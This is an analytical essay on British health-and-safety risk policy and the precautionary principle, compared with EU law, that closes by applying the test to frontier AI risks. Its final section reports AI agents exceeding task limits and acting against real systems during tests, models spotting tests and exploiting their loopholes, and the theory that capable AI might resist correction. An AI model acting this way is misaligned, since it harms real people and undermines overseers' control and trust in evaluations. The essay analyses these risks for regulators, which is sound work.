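| Every year | 50 | £50 million | £500 million |

The factor of 10 suits the second case best, because 1 in 5,000 a year is the HSE's limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people. For the rarer accident, an inspector might use a factor of 2, which would reduce the cost limit to £100. Even in the second case, the cost limit could be anywhere from £10,000 to £1 million if the true frequency might be ten times higher or lower than estimated.

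The third case shows the result of putting a worst-case scenario directly into the calculation. Doing so mistakes the HSE's assumption that an event will happen for an estimate of its frequency. A disaster that may never happen would be counted as an annual event, which would justify spending a million times as much as in the first case. Every such hazard would also fall far into the unacceptable band, where the HSE does not normally use cost-benefit analysis.

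The calculation can still be used in reverse, to find how likely the accident must be for a measure to pass the test. A measure that costs £50,000 a year would pass if the accident were more likely than 1 in 10,000 a year. Officials who cannot agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above or below this threshold. If they cannot, the calculation will not settle whether the measure passes.

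Under the HSE's guidance for major hazards, inspectors invoke the precautionary principle when there is good reason to expect serious harm but the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure. When uncertainty is large, firms should adopt measures that are "prima-facie reasonable". Uncertainty about the risk therefore weakens a firm's case for refusing a measure, but it does not oblige the firm to adopt an extravagant one.

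### Choosing controls without a probability

The HSE usually starts with good practice, which it takes from sources such as regulations, approved codes, official guidance and industry standards. According to its *ALARP "at a glance"*, the HSE can decide the great majority of cases this way. It reserves formal techniques such as cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. Even then, a firm cannot use cost-benefit analysis as its only argument or as a reason to fall below existing standards.

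Good practice removes the need for a new calculation because the HSE assumes that cost and risk were properly balanced when the practice was adopted. It also applies however brief the exposure. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, for example, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine for only a minute.

For a new hazard, the HSE looks for a comparable one whose controls it can transfer or adapt. This is how a worst-case scenario can lead to a proportionate decision. When the HSE treats a suspected carcinogen as a known one, for example, it does not have to put a monetary value on the deaths that could result, because regulators have already considered the cost of the controls for known carcinogens.

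Borrowed controls still cost more for the benefit they bring. Suppose the usual controls cost £2 million for each cancer death they prevent, which equals the HSE's 2001 value for preventing one. If a new chemical has only a 10% chance of causing cancer, the same controls cost an average of £20 million for each death prevented. The cost is then ten times the benefit, about the largest disproportion that the HSE's rules of thumb clearly support. If the chance were 1%, the cost would be 100 times the benefit, and the full set of controls would be hard to defend on these grounds.

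Good practice can also become outdated or prove inadequate. It is not legally binding by itself, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation emphasised in a new policy on good practice, published alongside Wangmo's report in autumn 2026. A firm may still have to do more than its industry usually does. But a measure that is standard in new plants may be too expensive to add to an old one.

The HSE also prefers removing a danger to controlling it with equipment or procedures, especially where a failure would have severe consequences. Its example is the RBMK reactor, the type used at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, water turning to steam in the reactor's core speeds up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and more steam, and the reaction can run out of control. The HSE said its inspectors would not license such a reactor in Britain. They could reject the design because of this flaw without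 first estimating how often it would cause an accident.

Where a hazard remains, the HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, with a ban as the last resort. Bans are easier to justify when there is a good substitute. For example, raw lead in glazes once poisoned many British pottery workers. Manufacturers developed glazes that contained less lead or released less of it into the body, and the law then banned the dangerous glazes. The industry kept making pottery, and by 2001 its workers' exposure to lead was relatively low.

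### Which risks and costs count

Firms normally have to consider only reasonably foreseeable risks. A firm need not plan for the collapse of a well-designed and well-maintained building unless there are warning signs, such as cracked walls, or the firm is demolishing it.

Unlikely events with extreme consequences are an exception. An ordinary office can ignore a severe earthquake, but a major chemical plant should consider one, because the earthquake could set off an even greater disaster.

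The courts have also limited what firms must foresee. In *Marshall v Gotham*, Lord Tucker said that a mine owner did not have to make a roof secure against an earthquake or an atom bomb, though it did have to deal with known geological hazards. Lord Mance held in *Baker* that safety should be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time. This is fair to employers, but it gives them little reason to look for new dangers. O'Leary points out that the ruling treats an employer who learns more than average about a risk more harshly than one who does nothing. For a new technology, that could discourage research that would reduce uncertainty.

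The risk must also be one the firm can control, which excludes the risk created when rail passengers decide to drive instead. The HSE generally excludes trivial and everyday risks too, unless the work makes them worse.

A firm can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, and any production it loses as a direct result. It must subtract savings, such as those from less damage to equipment, but need not subtract uncertain gains, such as a better reputation. It cannot count the extra cost of a luxury version when a standard one would work equally well.

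A company's ability to pay must not change the safety standard it has to meet, because otherwise a struggling company could undercut its competitors by exposing people to more danger. The rule may force some firms to stop activities they cannot afford to make safe. A measure can still be too expensive, but only if its cost is too high relative to the risk it removes.

### Risks that safety measures create

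Some precautions reduce one risk and increase another. The HSE notes in R2P2 that banning a solvent may lead firms to use a more hazardous one, and that a fan that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours. The HSE therefore compares the reduction in the original risk with any increase in others.

Under the guidance for major hazards, a firm must subtract any risk that a safety measure adds for workers from its benefit to neighbours, as far as the firm controls the added risk. For example, a chemical site could replace a large tank with many small drums, so that less of the chemical could escape at once. The neighbours would be safer, but workers would face new risks each time they changed a drum. Suppose the drums would prevent 0.02 deaths a year among neighbours and cause 0.005 among workers. The net benefit is 0.015 deaths prevented a year, worth £15,000 at £1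 million per death. If the cost can be up to 10 times the benefit, spending up to £150,000 a year on the drums would be justified.

This method gives a life lost because of the precaution the same weight as a life saved by it. The disproportion factor applies only afterwards, when the firm compares the net benefit with the cost.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including inaction. Under these versions, society should avoid anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein accepted the weaker claim that uncertainty is not a good reason to do nothing.

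Almost any decision could break that rule. If a government blocks nuclear power because of the danger of accidents, power companies may burn more coal, and the pollution may kill people. If it delays a new drug until it is sure the drug is safe, patients may die waiting, so the rule, applied consistently, would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

Sunstein thought people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the risks. A reactor accident is easier to picture than thousands of early deaths from dirty air, and people tend to fear a new danger more than they regret losing a possible benefit. The principle seems to give clear advice only because its users have already decided which risks to ignore. He still accepted a case for special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also considered the costs and dangers of the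 precautions.

This objection largely does not apply to R2P2. The HSE invokes the precautionary principle only where there is good reason to expect serious harm, and it does not require proof of safety before an activity can go ahead. It compares the risks of each option, including the option of doing nothing, takes account of any new risks, and then chooses between degrees of control.

An official may assume the worst about the original hazard but use a realistic estimate for the risks of the precaution. For example, a solvent that might cause cancer could be replaced with one that is known to catch fire. If the official assumes that the first solvent does cause cancer but counts fires only at their usual rate, the replacement will look safer even if the evidence about cancer is weak. Assuming the worst about both would be fairer, but it could leave the official with two frightening scenarios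 and no way to choose between them. The official would then have to compare the strength of the evidence for each. R2P2 allows this comparison but does not explain how to make it.

The other difficulty is that the comparison can leave out or discount lives that could be saved in other ways. When the HSE considers railway safety, for instance, it cannot ask whether the money would save more lives in the health service, because that is a question for the government. It also counts the loss of a useful product as a cost of banning it. This is reasonable when the loss is mainly convenience. But if the product would have saved lives, a disproportion factor of 10 gives each of those lives a tenth of the weight of a life saved by the ban. An official can avoid this by counting deaths from delay as an added risk, like the risk to the workers changing the drums.

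## British guidance and the European Commission's 2000 communication compared

Britain belonged to the European Union when the HSE wrote R2P2, so its government also had to work within EU law on precaution. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had explained its approach in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, published in February 2000. That December, the EU's heads of government met in Nice and backed a resolution endorsing the communication's "broad lines" (the text is in the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions*). ILGRA called its 2002 guidance "broadly consistent" with the communication. The two texts agree closely on when to invoke the precautionary principle but differ on how to weigh costs and who must supply the evidence.

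The European Commission wanted governments to be free to act before the science was complete. It also wanted to stop them from using precaution as disguised protectionism, for example by citing a health scare to keep out foreign goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had already heard a dispute over the EU's restrictions on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The communication therefore discusses trade at much greater length than the British guidance does.

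### The two texts point by point

| | EU communication (2000) | British guidance (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Scientists have identified a possible harm but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | There is good reason to expect harm, but the science is too uncertain to assess the risk |
| Level of protection | A political decision, within a commitment to a high level | A political decision |
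| Proportionality | Measures must suit the chosen level and not aim at zero risk; a ban is sometimes the only possible response | Measures must suit the required level; a ban is a last resort |
| Costs and benefits | Examine both, but give health more weight than economic considerations | Examine both, with no stated priority for health |
| Evidence | Producers supply it where a product needs prior approval; otherwise, decide case by case | The hazard's creator normally supplies at least the information needed for a decision |
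| Duration | Keep measures while the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society | Review measures actively and revise them when uncertainty falls |

Under the European Commission's approach, officials should attempt all four steps of a risk assessment before invoking the precautionary principle: identify the hazard, describe its effects, estimate how many people or how much of the environment it would reach, and combine these findings into an estimate of the risk. They should also take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible, which ILGRA does not require.

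The European Commission's guidance on worst cases is less graded than the HSE's. When data are inadequate, the Commission suggests that a cautious approach "could be to opt for the worst-case hypothesis". It accepts that combining several such hypotheses will exaggerate the real risk, but sees some assurance in knowing that the risk is not underestimated. R2P2 is popularly summarised as telling regulators to default to the worst plausible case. That summary fits the Commission's passage better than it fits R2P2, although the word "could" makes the worst case optional.

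Both texts leave the level of protection to politicians, though for risks at work the UK Parliament had already settled much of this through the 1974 Act's test of reasonable practicability. The European Council added that the people who assess a risk must be functionally separate from those who decide what to do about it. This separation would have helped during the BSE crisis, when ministers asked scientific committees to recommend policy.

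Proportionality has different meanings in the EU and British systems. An EU official looks for the least restrictive measure that would achieve the level of protection politicians have chosen. An HSE inspector compares the cost of each measure with the risk it would remove. Suppose a filter reduces a factory's emissions to the chosen level, and a cheap seal would reduce them further. The EU official could stop at the filter, but the inspector would still ask for the seal. If the only way to reach the chosen level were extremely expensive, the EU official might still require it, whereas a British firm could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, unless the risk was in the unacceptable band. The two approaches overlap, because EU courts also ask whether a measure's disadvantages are out of proportion to its aim.

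The two systems are closer on consistency. The European Commission wants precautionary measures to resemble those already used in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete. The HSE does much the same when it applies the controls for a known carcinogen to a suspected one.

The European Commission and ILGRA both want officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, including those that cannot be expressed in money. But the Commission says public health should "undoubtedly" have more weight than economic considerations, and the Nice resolution gives health priority. ILGRA summarised that resolution in an annex but left out the priority. It may have done so for brevity, and the gross disproportion test already favours safety in British workplace law. Still, an official who read only ILGRA's summary would not learn that the EU had ranked health above cost.

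Neither text sets a fixed expiry date for precautionary measures. The European Commission calls them provisional but ties their duration to the progress of science. WTO rules on food safety and animal and plant health require a government that acts on insufficient evidence to seek better information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The Commission adds that a shortage of money should not excuse long delays in this work. ILGRA suggests promising a review in advance if officials are confident that research will reduce the uncertainty by a known date.

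### Weak, moderate and strong precaution

ILGRA describes three general attitudes to precaution, including weak and strong precaution. Under weak precaution, regulators intervene only when they have positive scientific evidence of a risk and can show that intervention is cost-effective. They rarely ban anything and give no weight to societal concerns. Under strong precaution, the person who creates the risk must show that the activity is safe, cost-effectiveness counts for little, and bans are likely.

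Moderate precaution, like weak precaution, starts with a presumption in favour of markets and innovation, but strong societal concern can sometimes override it. Regulators can require the risk's creator to prove its case where circumstances justify it, and can impose a ban as a last resort.

ILGRA says the government's attitude to precaution should reflect a commitment to sustainable development, but does not say outright which attitude to adopt. Most of its advice is moderate. However, its description of moderate precaution keeps the weak version's presumption that regulators need positive evidence of risk. This conflicts with ILGRA's own test for invoking the precautionary principle, under which a plausible theory of harm can be enough. Officials could therefore cite the description to justify delay or the test to justify action.

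In *Legal Aspects of the Precautionary Principle*, a 2018 briefing for the British Academy, the legal scholar Joanne Scott also concluded that the EU had adopted a moderate version of the principle, constrained by science and by the general rules of risk management.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Regulators in Western countries normally have to show reasonable grounds before interfering with an activity. ILGRA holds that invoking the precautionary principle shifts this burden towards whoever creates the hazard. The hazard creator should generally provide at least the information officials need to make a decision. Departments can decide how much more to demand under each regulatory system.

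The British guidance is more precautionary on this point than the European Commission's communication. Under EU law, companies must do the research for products that need approval before sale, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Officials can transfer this task to the producer in particular cases, but the Commission rejects doing so as a general principle.

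ILGRA makes an exception for research that would be valuable to society but that private companies are unlikely to do. The government may then have to pay for it, as with studies of the harm climate change could cause.

Strict licensing systems differ in how much of the work they leave to the company. Applicants for a nuclear licence and for pesticide approval must both supply scientific evidence. The nuclear applicant also assesses the risk, and the regulator challenges it to explain why it cannot reduce the risk further. For pesticides, the regulator assesses the risk and has to show that the product is acceptably safe.

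ILGRA attributes the nuclear system to people's dread of radiation and to the lack of a safe threshold for mutations that can lead to cancer. Because there is no safe dose, the goal is to keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable, and the operator usually knows most about what else it could do to reduce exposure. Pesticide regulators reject chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes. For other chemicals, they usually use animal tests to set an intake at which they expect no effect. They can then judge a product against that limit without knowing much about how the company works.

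Shifting the "burden of proof" can therefore mean making a company gather evidence, assess the risk, or persuade the regulator that the risk is acceptable. A rule may shift only some of these tasks. The regulator still needs its own expertise, because a company has an interest in the results of its research.

Scott makes a similar point about EU law. Under the EU's main chemicals law, for example, a substance needs prior authorisation only if regulators have already shown that it is hazardous or have evidence that it probably has serious effects. The company has to justify using it only after regulators have done this.

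### How consistently the EU has followed its guidance

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined how the EU applied the principle in practice in 15 cases: eight pieces of legislation, three regulatory decisions and four court rulings. It rated each as weak, moderate or strong according to the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required and the action taken.

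Garnett and Parsons rated three of the eight laws as strong, three as moderate and two as weak. A directive on genetically modified organisms was strong because it required companies to test their products in the field and get approval before selling them. A directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment was moderate because its restrictions were open to review as evidence improved. None of the laws specified what new evidence would justify a review or who had to produce it.

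The decisions and rulings were more uniform. Garnett and Parsons rated five of the seven as weak because the authorities demanded firm evidence of harm. For example, the EU's top court ruled against Dutch restrictions on breakfast cereals with added vitamins because the Netherlands had not shown a real threat to health. The main exception was the ban on exports of British beef during the BSE crisis, which Britain challenged. Britain lost in 1998, when the court held that EU institutions could act before the "reality and seriousness" of a health risk became fully apparent.

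Garnett and Parsons concluded that EU legislators had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently, while the courts had followed it more closely by requiring plausible evidence of a hazard. Their evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, because two or three conflicting laws are enough to show inconsistency. Their evidence for the second is weaker, because they considered only court cases between member states and EU institutions, and several of these concerned national rules that kept out food on sale elsewhere in the EU. The court had a strong reason to protect free trade in such cases, whatever it thought about precaution.

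At least one rating also looks wrong. In 2008, EU ministers made the more cautious choice by rejecting a proposal to allow antimicrobial washes for poultry carcasses, but Garnett and Parsons list the decision as the rejection of a ban. The pesticide company Syngenta funded the research while challenging EU restrictions on its products, although Garnett and Parsons state that the views are theirs.

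Garnett and Parsons rated a 2013 directive that applies the British ALARP test to major accidents in offshore oil and gas operations as weak precaution, because it requires good evidence and weighs costs against benefits. Engineers understand many of the dangers on an oil rig well enough to assess them, so the HSE would not need the precautionary principle for those dangers, and the weak rating does not mean that the test gives workers little protection. The rating is a fairer warning about using the test alone for a hazard nobody can estimate.

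### The Pfizer judgment

The best-known EU ruling on precaution concerned antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The EU withdrew its authorisation for several of them because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Scientists disagreed about whether the danger was real and how large it was. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, argued that the EU had assessed the risk badly and misapplied the precautionary principle.

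The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in two parallel cases on 11 September 2002, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

The court held that a risk assessment did not have to prove conclusively that the danger was real. But a government could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a phrase quoted in *Precautionary principle new developments in the case law*. It needed a scientific assessment of how likely and how serious the harm would be. Scott notes that the assessment had to be as thorough as possible, and reliable enough for officials to understand what was at stake.

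This standard is close to the British requirement for a good reason to expect harm. The main difference is how bad the harm must be. The HSE invokes the principle only for serious harm, whereas the EU's courts ask whether a risk exceeds what society will accept. The EU could therefore, in principle, take precautions against a fairly minor harm.

*Pfizer* was about what the EU was allowed to do. Scott found that EU courts rarely used the principle to force reluctant authorities to act, with two important exceptions. In a case brought by Sweden, the court annulled the European Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat because two studies had raised reasonable doubts about its safety. The other case concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Waddenzee, a Dutch coastal area rich in birds. The court ruled that authorities could approve a project affecting a protected site only if no reasonable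 scientific doubt remained about lasting damage to it. A government could still approve a harmful project for reasons of overriding public interest.

### The criticism of British practice

Britain had a reputation for preferring case-by-case judgement to general principles. According to the British Academy's *From pragmatism to principle in environmental policy*, British officials in the 1980s defended a flexible approach to acid rain, waste and water quality against what they saw as rigid "continental" standards. Alan Patterson and Tim Gray criticised this preference in "Unprincipled?", a 2012 article on the government's "pragmatic approach to the precautionary principle".

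In 2013 the EU restricted several neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, because they might be harming bees. Britain opposed the restrictions, and its chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, described the precautionary principle as balancing all the risks and benefits of action or inaction and making a proportionate response. In *The Providential Principle*, Monbiot (2013) objected that this was not the principle Britain had signed up to in the Rio Declaration, and accused Walport of using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, which the declaration forbids.

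Monbiot was right that Walport's definition of the precautionary principle omitted scientific uncertainty, which distinguishes the principle from ordinary risk management. But the rest of Walport's definition has precedents. The European Commission also requires proportionality and an examination of costs and benefits, and the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. An official can accept all these conditions and still conclude that the evidence about bees justified action.

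Scott reports that the EU introduced further restrictions in 2018, after much more data had confirmed the risk to bees, and that its General Court upheld the original ones. The later evidence makes Britain's initial opposition look less prudent. Patterson and McLean's *The precautionary principle at work* examined the British response to the decline in bees and described the government's commitment to the principle as notional. The charge of pragmatism is harder to apply to ILGRA's guidance itself, which gives officials a clear reason to act under uncertainty. Its weakness is how much freedom it leaves them to decide when the evidence is good enough.

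### Precaution in British law since Brexit

Leaving the EU made the precautionary principle more prominent in British legislation. The Environment Act 2021 lists it among five environmental principles, and the UK government's *Environmental principles policy statement* (2023) explains how to apply them. Since 1 November 2023, ministers have had a legal duty to give "due regard" to this statement when making policy, as RPA's *Environmental Principles Policy Statement* (2024) notes.

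The duty does not apply to policy on defence, national security, tax or spending, or to individual planning and licensing decisions. Ministers must consider the statement, but they can choose a policy that damages the environment if they think the public interest requires it. Before the Act, Scott pointed out that the law preparing for Brexit did not carry over the EU's commitment to a high level of environmental protection. Without that commitment, British courts could come to interpret the principle less strictly.

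The UK government applies the precautionary principle when there is plausible evidence that a policy could cause serious or irreversible environmental damage, but scientists are uncertain how likely or severe the damage would be. The worse the potential damage, the less certainty ministers need before they act. This resembles ILGRA's test, but the statement contains no presumption that the creator of a hazard should supply the evidence.

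Current UK government policy is more favourable to new technology than ILGRA's guidance. ILGRA lists novelty as a reason for regulators to be cautious, even when there is little scientific uncertainty. The government now says that new technologies should not have to meet a higher safety standard than existing ones if the level of risk is comparable, and that the precautionary principle should delay an innovation only when a plausible risk of serious or irreversible harm outweighs the actual and potential benefits. This protects useful inventions from unfair treatment, but officials may be unable to tell whether the risks are comparable when a technology is new. Developers can also usually describe the hoped-for benefits more precisely than anyone can describe the unknown harms.

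The statement covers only the natural environment. The UK government acknowledges that other laws may require precaution in other areas, such as food safety and human health. For dangers at work, the 1974 Act and the HSE's own policy therefore still matter more than the new duty.

In February 2025 the Office for Environmental Protection, the watchdog that the 2021 Act created, reported on how the duty was working. It saw "positive early signs" but wanted the government to do more, according to its *Positive start to implementation of EPPS but more can be done*. The UK government welcomed the report that May in its *Government response to the Office for Environmental Protection review of implementation* (2025), which addresses the watchdog's eight recommendations.

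Britain has also cited the European Commission's communication, among other legal authorities, to defend a fishing ban against a challenge by the EU. In 2024 Britain closed its North Sea waters to sandeel fishing, mainly to protect the seabirds that eat the fish. The EU, whose boats had caught most of the sandeels, took the dispute to arbitration. In 2025 the tribunal accepted that Britain had relied on the best available scientific advice, but found that it had not properly considered whether the ban in English waters was proportionate, because it had given too little attention to the EU's fishing rights.

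## Whether frontier AI risks meet the British test for precaution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that want to regulate frontier AI. AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

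One way to decide is to apply the HSE's test, which asks whether there is good reason to expect serious harm and whether the science is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. That alone does not justify applying the principle to the whole technology, because experts may understand one danger from a model far better than another. Three of the most serious hazards give different results:

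| Hazard | Main reason to expect serious harm | Can experts assess the risk? | Approach under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Analogy with known diseases, and a plausible account of how AI could help | Not with confidence | Precautionary principle |
| Cyberattacks | Direct evidence | Mostly, for current models and familiar attacks | Ordinary caution, with exceptions |
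| Loss of human control | Theory, with evidence for some of its steps | No | Precautionary principle, on weaker grounds |

### Help with biological weapons

An AI model might guide someone with no training through laboratory work that normally requires an expert. If that person made a dangerous pathogen, many people could die. The possible harm is easy to establish by analogy, since natural epidemics have killed millions and several states have developed biological weapons. It is harder to show that AI would make an attack more likely.

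Some of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge, in which frontier models have outperformed experts on questions about biology and how to fix failed experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out.

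In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the stages of building a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

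Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

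The trial is only weak evidence of safety, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed an important effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an official thinks AI is equally likely to double a novice's odds or make no difference. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, its failure to find an effect should lower the official's estimate that AI doubles the odds from 50% to about 40%.

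The trial is also of limited use for judging the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models of 2025 made frequent mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and many participants may not have known how to get the best from them. Both problems could shrink as models improve and people get used to them. Another obstacle in the laboratory was manual skill, which is difficult to learn from text, and better models may not remove it quickly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

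Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high.

To estimate the risk of an attack, officials would need to know not only how much AI helps but also how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials and equipment that the trial supplied, and what they would make. A 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success would add little danger if almost nobody tried and much more if many people did. Nobody can estimate these factors with confidence, so help with biological weapons meets both parts of the test. The trial is more useful for deciding how strong the precautions should be than for deciding whether to take any.

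### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the good reason comes from direct evidence. Criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real attacks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and researchers can measure much of what the models can do.

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a computer with access to the network but had no login details for it. They had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

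*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

The simulation may not represent a real company well enough, which is an example of what the HSE calls modelling uncertainty. This is a bigger problem than the small number of runs, because 12 successes in 12 attempts still imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, at 95% confidence.

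Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and an important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. But AISI thought better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

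Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The results support AISI's finding of rapid progress but suggest that some targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra.

These tests do not show how much damage attackers will do. In early November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping companies find and fix far more security flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since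 September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI more often before the total number of attacks rises. The attackers also exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download, so their success is poor evidence of what criminals could do with a model that was as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but had no safeguards.

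Most of the cyber risk still calls for ordinary caution. As at Pinner Fair, experts can assess the danger without a numerical probability. Security experts know how attackers break into networks and which defences hinder them, and they can study attacks as they occur. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. After the Zero Energy result, it urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which would be pointless if nobody could assess the risk. In this respect the risk resembles ILGRA's example of a large chemical plant, which is dangerous but well understood.

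The case for the precautionary principle is stronger when the attack would have no close precedent, such as one that shut down several countries' payment systems at once. It is also stronger for models that do not exist yet. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models had solved Zero Energy, which AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected to "hold for a lot longer". A regulator could therefore assess the cyber risk from today's models in the ordinary way and still need the precautionary principle for next year's.

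### Loss of human control

Loss of control would mean that an AI system acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they could not stop it or undo the damage. Nothing like this has happened on a large scale, so the case for expecting serious harm is mainly theoretical.

The theory begins with the difficulty of checking what aims a model has acquired in training. Whatever its aims, a system might achieve them more reliably if people could not switch it off or change it, an argument known as instrumental convergence. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist correction, and it might behave well until it could resist successfully. Critics can question each step, including whether a system trained to be helpful would pursue any aim so single-mindedly.

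There is some evidence that AI agents (models that can carry out a series of actions on their own) exceed their instructions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people beyond the limits of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing.

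Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

These incidents make the theory more credible, but they were far less serious than the disaster it predicts. AISI was able to pause its tests and change the conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the model would behave in situations OpenAI did not test.

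Good behaviour in a test for loss of control is weaker evidence of safety if the AI model can recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The HSE does not usually face this difficulty, since a chemical, for example, has the same effects whether or not anyone is testing it.

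The uncertainty is clearly too great for an ordinary risk assessment. There is no record of comparable disasters from which to estimate a probability, and researchers disagree about the process that would cause one. The precautionary principle applies if the theory gives good enough reason to expect harm, and whether it does is the most disputed part of the classification.

### Whether the harms are too speculative

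A sceptic could argue that AI catastrophes fail the "good reason" requirement. The HSE's examples begin with something known, such as a suspected carcinogen to which workers are exposed, whereas predictions about AI escaping human control often concern systems that nobody has built. Peer reviewers can check the reasoning behind these predictions, but they cannot test the conclusion by experiment. The Regulatory Policy Committee also ranks theory below direct evidence and analogy.

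This argument succeeds against some warnings. If someone claims that a future model might wipe out humanity but cannot explain how, a regulator has no causal hypothesis to examine, and the size of the imagined disaster does not make up for that.

The argument is less convincing about biological weapons. People have made weapons from deadly pathogens, and AI companies' own tests have failed to rule out that models could meaningfully help novices do so. The doubt is mostly about how much the models would increase the likelihood of harm, and the HSE's test can be met even if harm is only remotely likely.

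Loss of control is a closer case, and the answer depends on the harm in question. An agent could plausibly cause serious damage by exceeding its instructions. Agents have already acted against real systems without permission, and some models can break into well-protected networks when their safeguards are off. A regulator can take this danger seriously without believing that the agent has any lasting aim of its own. The claim that AI systems could permanently overpower humanity requires several further assumptions. It could still pass the test, but its supporters would have to state each assumption clearly enough for other researchers to challenge it.

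Some proposals for AI would invoke precaution more readily than the British test does. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most dangerous categories of model until researchers develop better tests. Under this version of the principle, a suspected risk of severe harm is enough to require developers to prove that a system is safe, unless scientists already agree that it is. The British test requires more than suspicion and does not demand proof of safety.

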